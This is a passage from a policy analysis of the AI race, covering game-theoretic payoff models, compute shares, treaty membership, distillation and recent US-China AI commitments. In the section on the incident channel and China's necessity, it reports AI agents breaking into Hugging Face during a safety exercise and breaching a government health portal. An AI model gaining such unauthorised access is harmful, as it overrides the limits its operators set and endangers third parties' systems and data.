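second: −(1 − π)D.

Being first is better than being second by πV − I, which does not depend on D. If π = 0.5, V = 10, I = 1 and D = 20, the first state expects a payoff of −6 and the second expects −10. Each would therefore rather be first, even though deploying leaves it worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −16 and −20, but the advantage of being first is still 4. Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2 to 22, and doubling D extends it to 42.

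Tan contrasts the race to AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first nuclear strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war is only a reason not to strike. In the race to AGI, the state that waits also suffers the catastrophe.

But the state that waits suffers it for certain only if its rival deploys anyway. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the state holds back, and let both get zero if nobody deploys. Waiting then brings −q(1 − π)D, and deploying first is better only if

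πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

In the example, the state deploys only if q is above 60 per cent. If D doubles, q has to be above 80 per cent, so a worse catastrophe does deter a state that thinks its rival might hold back. Tan's result is the special case in which q is 1. Tan defends it by arguing that a rival accelerates by default once the race has begun, whereas Abraham and colleagues analysed the choice before it begins. But a leader that slowed down would hope to change that default.

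Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the gain from being first rises from 4 to 6 when D is 20, and to 8 when D is 40. So a state that thinks it is the responsible one may race harder the more it fears a catastrophe.

One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the value of a safe AGI with the second state. With D at 20, the suicide region closes only if the second state gets about 48 per cent of that value. The second state would find it hard to believe a promise to share that much if AGI gave the winner power over everyone else.

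### Would a confident leader sign a treaty?

A leader might prefer a treaty to holding back alone, since a treaty would require its rivals to slow down at the same time. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when two powers would join such a treaty and keep to it. Their report is about AI chips that could prove what computations they had run, or block forbidden ones.

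They set the value of the treaty at 1 for each side. Let U be the value of winning a race, d the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that a state wins if it breaks the treaty first. Defeat and catastrophe both count as zero. Keeping the treaty is better if

U(1 − d)w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and d = 0.1. With these values, the treaty is stable as long as w is below 0.74. Fast detection helps because it keeps w close to one half. Chips that enforce the rules directly would make a breach harder, but a state that got around them could gain more, since the chips would still constrain its rivals.

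The same condition applies to a leader deciding whether to join. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so on these figures it narrowly prefers to stay out. Aarne and Petrie say that such a leader may still want to join given plausible values. With the other figures unchanged, it would prefer to join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if the value of winning were below about 1.39.

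The leader expects 1.08 from racing, so, like the firm with a lead of 0.3, it has too good a position to give up for equal treatment. The laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning and expects only 0.27 from racing, so it has a lot to gain from a treaty. It could offer concessions that raise the treaty's value to the leader above 1.08. Because the leader is a necessary actor, it can demand concessions in return for signing, much as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

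Aarne and Petrie count defeat as no better than catastrophe, which probably makes the treaty look more attractive than it is. They concede that states would rather lose to other humans than to AI. If defeat were worth 0.3, the leader would expect about 1.13 from racing, and the laggard would have to offer more.

### How people and language models play

All these models assume players who calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which online participants played in pairs, with 338 participants in the main analysis. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but risked losing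 everything. That risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe, being further ahead made unsafe play less likely, but this was only just statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11). Among players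 who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

The copying is encouraging for a leader that wants to set an example, but the researchers didn't assign the rivals' choices at random, and they warn against treating the pattern as cause and effect. The game also left out the main reason to follow a cautious leader in a real race, which is to avoid a shared catastrophe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so players were in no danger from a rival's recklessness.

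In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from people. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

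Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move supplied 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, the model that came closest to the human rate. It supplied 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, which played much more safely than people did.

The models were also easy to steer. Among those that Pham and colleagues tested with a full range of risk descriptions, describing the company's executive as the most daring rather than the most cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well language models understand such a game. In a comprehension test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of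 the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent.

A government that simulated an AI race with language models could therefore get a restrained or a reckless result by changing the model or a sentence in the prompt. The human experiment is a better guide to how people react to a rival, but not necessarily to how governments react.

### Does the answer change with more than two players?

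A leading developer may have several rivals that could reach the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's September model has only two firms, but its logic extends to five. If α stays at 2 and g at one half, and progress by each of the four rivals lowers the leader's profits at a rate of 0.25, the rivals together hurt the leader as much as the single rival did, and the cutoffs are still 0.5 and 1. But if even one rival keeps racing until it is in front, the danger is as great as if all five firms had raced, and the others are better off racing too.

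Between the cutoffs, the leader's example therefore works only if all four rivals follow. With a lead of 0.1, the leader needs at least a 17 per cent chance that all four will do so. If their decisions are independent, that means about a 64 per cent chance for each rival. No smaller group of followers is a tipping set, because the last holdout can undo everyone else's restraint.

The main result of *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it stop and face the same choice, until the last one stops too. The result requires every firm to see immediately when another stops and to be sure that all the others are rational. Both conditions are harder to meet with four rivals than with one.

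In Tan's model, waiting looks more futile to a state the more rivals it has. In the numerical example, a state deploys only if the chance that at least one rival will deploy is above 60 per cent, so it would wait if it had a single rival with a 50 per cent chance of deploying. With four such rivals, the chance that at least one deploys is 94 per cent, and the state would deploy first even if D doubled.

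Having more rivals can make an agreement more attractive, because a state with four equally strong rivals is less likely to win a race than a state with one. On Aarne and Petrie's figures, even a 40 per cent chance of winning would make racing worth only 0.54, about half as much as the treaty. A race among more states may therefore include more that would like an agreement, but also more that could break it.

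Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five language models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. These figures don't isolate the effect of adding competitors, because the payoffs and prompt lengths also changed.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed speed, g, and this assumption matters for any number of players. If developers that slow down move researchers to safety work, g rises and firms give up less by pacing than the model suggests. But some safety research may need access to the most capable systems, in which case slowing the frontier would also slow safety research. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the cutoffs would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 0.6 and 1.2. At a hazard of 0.55, firms that could have sustained pacing before would then only race.

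Firms are also an imperfect stand-in for states. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. They point out that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the wider losses. A government answerable for its citizens' lives might care more about those losses. It may also fear a rival's victory more than a firm fears losing customers, which resembles a larger β. It would then gain more from slowing down together with its rival, but it would be no more willing to slow down first.

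## How many actors would an agreement have to cover, and for how long?

Each additional rival makes restraint harder to sustain, so the prospects for an agreement depend on how many states and firms are at or near the frontier. They also depend on how long everyone else would need to reach it. An agreement could include every capable developer at first and still fail a few years later because others had caught up.

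### Who has the computing power?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) presents a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15 per cent, according to a summary reposted by Human Progress. But the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

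In October 2026, the AI research institute Epoch AI published broader estimates using customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures.

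China's share varies a good deal with the measure.

| Measure | China's share |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 18% |
| Electrical power of the chips | about 11% |
| Computing power supplied since 2022 | about 10% |
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips | just over 5% |

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) attributes the gap between the first and third rows to China's reliance on less powerful chips. The power figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The ownership figure is for the end of 2025 and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

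Smuggling accounts for part of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is a common AI chip that Epoch uses as a unit of computing power. The world total was then about 20 million H100-equivalents, since Google owned about 5 million, or roughly a quarter. On the median estimate, smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points to China's share.

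Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese developers have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million are in foreign clouds. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million in foreign clouds. A treaty would have to specify whether rented compute counts towards the country that hosts it or the country whose developers use it.

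### Owners and users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the companies that train frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column assumes a world total of 20 million.

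| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Approximate share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3% |

An agreement among these five developers would have covered most of the leading models but only about 31 per cent of the world's AI compute. An agreement among the five big owners would have covered 71 per cent. Much of that compute wasn't used for frontier research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta also use their chips to recommend content and choose advertisements. The owners matter to an agreement among developers because they could rent spare chips to a newcomer that hadn't signed.

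The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of frontier models in the Epoch database that Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, charts. They are far from equal, though. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were all ahead of it. (Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so this gap is hard to compare with earlier ones.)

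### How many would have to join?

Suppose an agreement works if its members together have at least a certain share of the world's compute. An actor's importance then depends on how often the agreement would fall short without it, and the actor's own share is a poor guide to that.

The Banzhaf index measures how decisive each actor is in reaching the required coverage. An actor is critical to a group if the group meets that coverage with the actor but falls short without it. An actor's index is the number of groups it is critical to, divided by the sum of these numbers for all actors.

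Take Pilz and colleagues' shares and split the remaining 10 per cent equally between two other actors. If the agreement has to cover 85 per cent, five groups are large enough:

- the United States and China, with 90 per cent
- the United States and both small actors, with exactly 85 per cent
- the United States, China and the first small actor, with 95 per cent
- the United States, China and the second small actor, also with 95 per cent
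- all four.

The United States is critical to all five groups, China to three, and each small actor to one, for a total of ten. The index is therefore 50 per cent for the United States, 30 per cent for China and 10 per cent for each small actor. The next table adds higher thresholds and repeats the calculation with Epoch's newer shares, treating the other 18 per cent as two equal blocs.

| Required coverage | Index with shares of 75, 15, 5 and 5 | Index with shares of 72, 10, 9 and 9 |
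|---|---|---|
| 85% | US 50%, China 30%, others 10% each | US 40%, China 20%, others 20% each |
| 90% | US 50%, China 50%, others 0% | US 40%, China 20%, others 20% each |
| 95% | US 37.5%, China 37.5%, others 12.5% each | 25% each |

With the older shares, the two small actors can together replace China at a threshold of 85 per cent. At 90 per cent, the United States and China are both necessary and together sufficient, so they have equal power, although one has five times as much compute as the other. At 95 per cent, the two countries also need one of the small actors.

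With the newer shares, an agreement that has to cover 85 or 90 per cent needs the United States and any two of the other three, so China is no more important than either bloc. At 95 per cent, the agreement needs all four.

This difference follows from how compute is distributed. China is necessary if the required coverage is more than 100 per cent minus China's share, and the United States and China are together sufficient if it is no more than 100 per cent minus everyone else's share. Both conditions can hold only if China has more compute than all other countries apart from the United States combined. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, China had 15 per cent and those countries had 10 per cent, but in the newer estimates China has 10 per cent and they have 18 per cent. Even in Europe 2031's projection for 2031, China's 15 per cent is just below the combined 16 per cent for Europe (5 per cent)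 and the remaining countries (11 per cent).

So if chips are counted by location, there is no level of coverage for which the United States and China are both necessary and together sufficient. Counting by owner would add the data centres that American companies have abroad. If Washington could bind those too, the two governments might be sufficient for a higher level of coverage, but China would be no more necessary than before.

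The Banzhaf index also treats every possible group as equally likely to form, although the United States would find some partners much easier to recruit than others. The index shows which actors could in theory replace China, but not whether they would want to.

### When one project is enough

Coverage may be the wrong measure. If one careless project could cause a catastrophe, as in the weakest-link case, an agreement that covers 95 per cent of the world's compute may provide little safety.

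At the end of 2025, the other 5 per cent amounted to about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with that much compute could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. If a hundred companies had 10,000 H100-equivalents each, the uncovered share would be the same, but none of them could do this alone. The size of the project an outsider could carry out therefore matters more than the total compute outsiders have.

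If training a capability takes 10²⁶ operations and an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training run needs roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That many chips made up about 0.15 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so an agreement covering 99.8 per cent of the total would still have left outsiders enough for one such run.

Compute is also a poor guide to how close an outsider is to the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet the best Chinese models perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

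### How quickly does the requirement fall?

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so the same capability takes less compute each year. This is progress in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need

10²⁶ / rᵗ

operations after t years. The rate is uncertain, so it helps to try a slower and a faster one. At three times a year, the requirement falls to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, and at six times a year to 2.8 × 10²⁴. The training run that took 29,000 H100s would then take about 3,200 or 800.

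The world's computing capacity is also growing. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would be almost elevenfold over two years. The share of the world's compute needed for this capability would therefore fall over two years by a factor of about 100 at the slower rate and 390 at the faster one.

A treaty that banned training runs above a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore become weaker every year. After two years of threefold annual improvement, a developer could stay just below the limit and train a system that would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep blocking the same capabilities, the members would have to lower the limit to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The treaty would then apply to many more developers, including some in countries that had no reason to take part in the original negotiations.

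How long an outsider needs to catch up depends on how much compute it has and whether it can get more. The table gives the time until an outsider has enough compute for a capability that now requires more than it has. In each cell, the first figure assumes that efficiency improves sixfold each year, and the second assumes threefold.

| Outsider's compute as a share of today's requirement | If its compute stays the same | If its compute grows 3.3 times a year |
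|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.3–2.1 years | 0.8–1.0 years |
| One hundredth | 2.6–4.2 years | 1.5–2.0 years |
| One thousandth | 3.9–6.3 years | 2.3–3.0 years |

If outsiders can buy chips as fast as everyone else, even an outsider that starts with a thousandth of the necessary compute would reach the full amount in about three years or less. Restricting outsiders' chip supply roughly doubles that time at the slower rate of improvement and lengthens it by about two thirds at the faster one. Restrictions can therefore keep the membership small for substantially longer, but not permanently.

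### Copying shortens the wait

These times apply only if outsiders develop the capability themselves. They may instead be able to download an open-weight model that has it. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run it on their own hardware. Once a model with a dangerous capability has been released this way, a cap on training doesn't contain that capability, and the developer can't recall the copies.

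Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones have varied. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) gave an average of about four months since January on Epoch's own capabilities index. By late November, however, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the lag might grow to nine months, because American developers had made their models harder to copy and Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

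The main method of copying is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model experiments until it solves a problem. A developer that copies the solutions can skip much of that experimentation. In one published test, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics exam after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model.

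Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but that the effect may not last.

Arithmetic supports the idea that Chinese developers have had help. Suppose that a follower always has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, that compute grows 3.3 times a year for both, and that both benefit equally from better algorithms. If L is the follower's lag in years, then

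(3.3 × r)ᴸ = 16.

China's calculated lag behind American developers is about 15 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and 11 months if it improves sixfold. The actual lag is about six and a half months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow closely behind American developers, which is within the calculated range. The estimates match partly by luck, since a country's total compute is only a rough guide to how much its best developers can put into one model.

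According to ChinaTalk, besides distilling the leaders' models, followers can reuse methods that the leaders have shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, steal secrets or read published research. All of these depend on somebody ahead of them making progress. If the leaders stopped, followers outside the agreement who were six months behind could catch up with existing models fairly quickly, but would then have to make further progress with their own compute and ideas. We therefore can't assume that they would be six months beyond today's frontier a year later.

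The type of agreement therefore matters. If developers agreed only to test new models for an extra six months before release, followers would also have to wait longer to copy those models. ChinaTalk suggests that the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. Such an agreement could keep its membership small for longer than a fixed cap could, because under a cap followers catch up while the leaders stand still.

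### Why the leading group stays small

Frontier AI systems are getting more expensive to build, even though the cost of reaching any given level of capability is falling. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and their hardware cost doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. If those trends continue, the largest system in 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts of power, 30 times as much as Colossus used.

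Few companies can afford this. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud and data-centre companies' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer that stops expanding falls behind quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. A company that had matched it in 2023 and then bought nothing would have had about a seventeenth as much by the end of 2025. That company would have dropped out of the leading group, but with threefold annual improvement in efficiency, it could still have trained a much more capable model than before, one that would have required nine times its compute in 2023.

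An agreement on how fast frontier AI advances could have few members for as long as the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising, but an agreement to stop anyone from acquiring a particular capability would need more members each year.

The cost may not keep rising so fast. OpenAI's compute has grown 4-fold each year and the world's 3.3-fold, so OpenAI's share has been rising, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI points out that continued scaling would eventually require the whole world to build data centres faster, although the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year. If the leaders' compute grew more slowly, their rivals could stay competitive more easily.

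A successful agreement could have the same effect. Suppose the leaders stop at a capability that costs $1 billion to train. In Pilz and colleagues' data, hardware performance per dollar improves by about a quarter each year. Combined with threefold or sixfold annual gains in efficiency, the cost would fall to about $70 million or $17 million, respectively, after two years. The gains might slow if the leaders also did less research, and outsiders would have nothing newer to copy. But more outsiders could afford to reach the frontier with each year that the members held it in place.

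## Are the United States and China both necessary, and are they enough?

Proposals for a demanding AI agreement usually begin with the United States and China. China's compute alone doesn't make it indispensable, since an agreement could cover 90 per cent of the world's computing capacity without China if enough other countries joined. The argument for including both therefore depends on what each would do if the other stayed out.

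### Would an agreement fail without one of them?

The United States is fairly clearly necessary. Most of the leading developers are American, so a limit on frontier AI that left them out would have little effect.

China is necessary for a less direct reason: Washington would probably refuse a treaty that left it out. China's best models are several months behind, and a treaty could in principle slow the leaders while China carried on. But President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) A government that believes this won't slow down while its closest rival keeps going. Russia became necessary to the Kyoto Protocol in much the same way, when the United States refused to ratify it.

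The American worry has some basis. If American developers slowed to half their normal speed while Chinese developers kept their normal pace, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in 13 months, or somewhat later if Chinese developers had less to copy. China also has a reason to keep going. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argued at a panel reported by the American broadcaster VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

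Both powers can also ignore rules that others make. A majority of the world's governments could adopt a rule that either power opposes, but they would have trouble enforcing it. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that neither power can fully deal with the risks of AI alone, and that the hard problems will require both to take part directly. He expects China's influence in international organisations to grow because the Trump administration dismisses global governance, while the organisations may lose influence.

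China is not necessary for everything, though. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved American systems. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Hugging Face break-in disproves Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim on CNBC in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". Washington could have required American firms to contain their agents better without asking Beijing for anything. China becomes necessary only when precautions would slow American firms so much that Washington won't impose them alone.

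### Would a deal between the two be enough?

Developers in the United States and China carry out nearly all known frontier training, so the two governments could slow frontier development on their own, at least for a while. They could keep others from gaining an existing capability only for a shorter time, because the compute needed to reproduce it falls every year. Whether the two countries are enough in the long run depends on whether others would follow them.

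Each power already leads a group of states. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure AI supply chains and has 26 signatories, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, and it has 37 members. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a safety rule, each could make access to its chips, models or minerals conditional on adopting the rule. States in both groups would then have a reason to adopt it, as in the tipping games where outsiders lose the benefits of membership.

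But neither group gives its leader much control. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia and Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration in mid-November and met Chinese leaders within days. Singapore wants to work with both American and Chinese AI systems, and Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. The Australian dialogue could be a first sign that cooperation between the United States and China is spreading, but Australia also has its own reasons to talk about safety, as its government's health portal had just been breached.

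Even if the United States and China are able to restrain AI, they may be unwilling to do so where it matters most to them. Werbach thinks neither is likely to give up using AI to find unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, to recruit spies through persuasion, or to disrupt enemy AI systems. A bilateral agreement could therefore cover all the leading developers and still leave out some of the most dangerous uses. Werbach also thinks AI may not always have only two leading powers.

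### What have they agreed so far?

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of shared principle after a meeting in Lima, not a treaty, although Werbach describes it as a signed agreement. Officials from the two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva that May.

Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 established boards for trade and investment. More specific AI commitments followed in September. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks that Bessent said focused on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree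 to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent announced on CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

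| | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits | What it should produce |
| Incident channel, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Military AI, November | Humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and no autonomy for major actions | AI should remain under human control | What counts as involvement or a major action, and how to check |

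The American and Chinese accounts from September differ only in what they call the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "super intelligence" throughout. The Chinese description, in Caixin with Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence.

The November accounts differ in substance. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That aim is general, and Xi may have meant it to cover civilian systems as much as weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no specific limits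 on military systems. So the only public evidence for the stricter version is what an American official said on television.

None of these commitments is a treaty, and neither government has published a way to verify any of them. They show that two rivals who distrust each other can agree on something. They are weaker evidence that the two could agree to restrain AI development, because none of the commitments would stop either side from training a more capable system.

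### What might the incident channel carry?

In September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the U.S.-China channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

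Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the servers had been in China, the break-in at Hugging Face might have required a call by Triolo's standard, but perhaps not by Chan's if nobody was badly hurt.

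A government also needs a reason to use the channel. Suppose an American agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company. If the Chinese discover this without a warning, there is a 20 per cent chance that they mistake it for a deliberate attack, which would mean a loss of 100 for the United States. A warning cuts that chance to 5 per cent but gives away technical secrets worth 5, so the expected loss from warning them is 5 + 5 = 10. If the United States keeps quiet and the Chinese have a probability d of discovering the intrusion, its expected loss is 20d. Warning them is therefore better for the United States only if d is above one half.

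On these invented figures, each side would report the accidents that the other was likely to notice anyway. The channel would help prevent an accidental war, but neither government would learn much from it about dangerous behaviour inside the other's laboratories. Better protection for disclosed information would help. If a warning gave away nothing, the United States would send one whenever d was above one quarter. Triolo similarly said that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

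Governments can only report what they know, and Triolo argues that both would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Each government would therefore have to regulate its own companies before the channel could work well.

The case for such a modest arrangement is that warnings between Washington and Beijing require only those two governments. Both are necessary and together they are sufficient, as the two parties to the INF Treaty were for a time. McGuire suggested that the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. She may be right if the two powers are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

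### Does "human involvement" limit military AI?

Under Bessent's wording, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human involvement would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm every strike. Even requiring confirmation of every strike may not achieve much, because an officer who has to approve 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each and is likely to accept most of the machine's recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on these recommendations unless the limits were clear.

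Both militaries also want to act faster than human approval allows. Liao said that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. In September, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Udinmwen (2026) stresses in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It would be hard to monitor in any case, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target.

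The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it may have less effect. Nuclear powers already had strong reasons to keep humans in control of launch decisions, whereas an army that waits for human approval on the battlefield may lose to one that doesn't.

### Are they still racing?

Officials from both the United States and China have publicly supported cooperation. In a speech at a dinner on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the new US-China dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade,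 technology and culture at the same dinner, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

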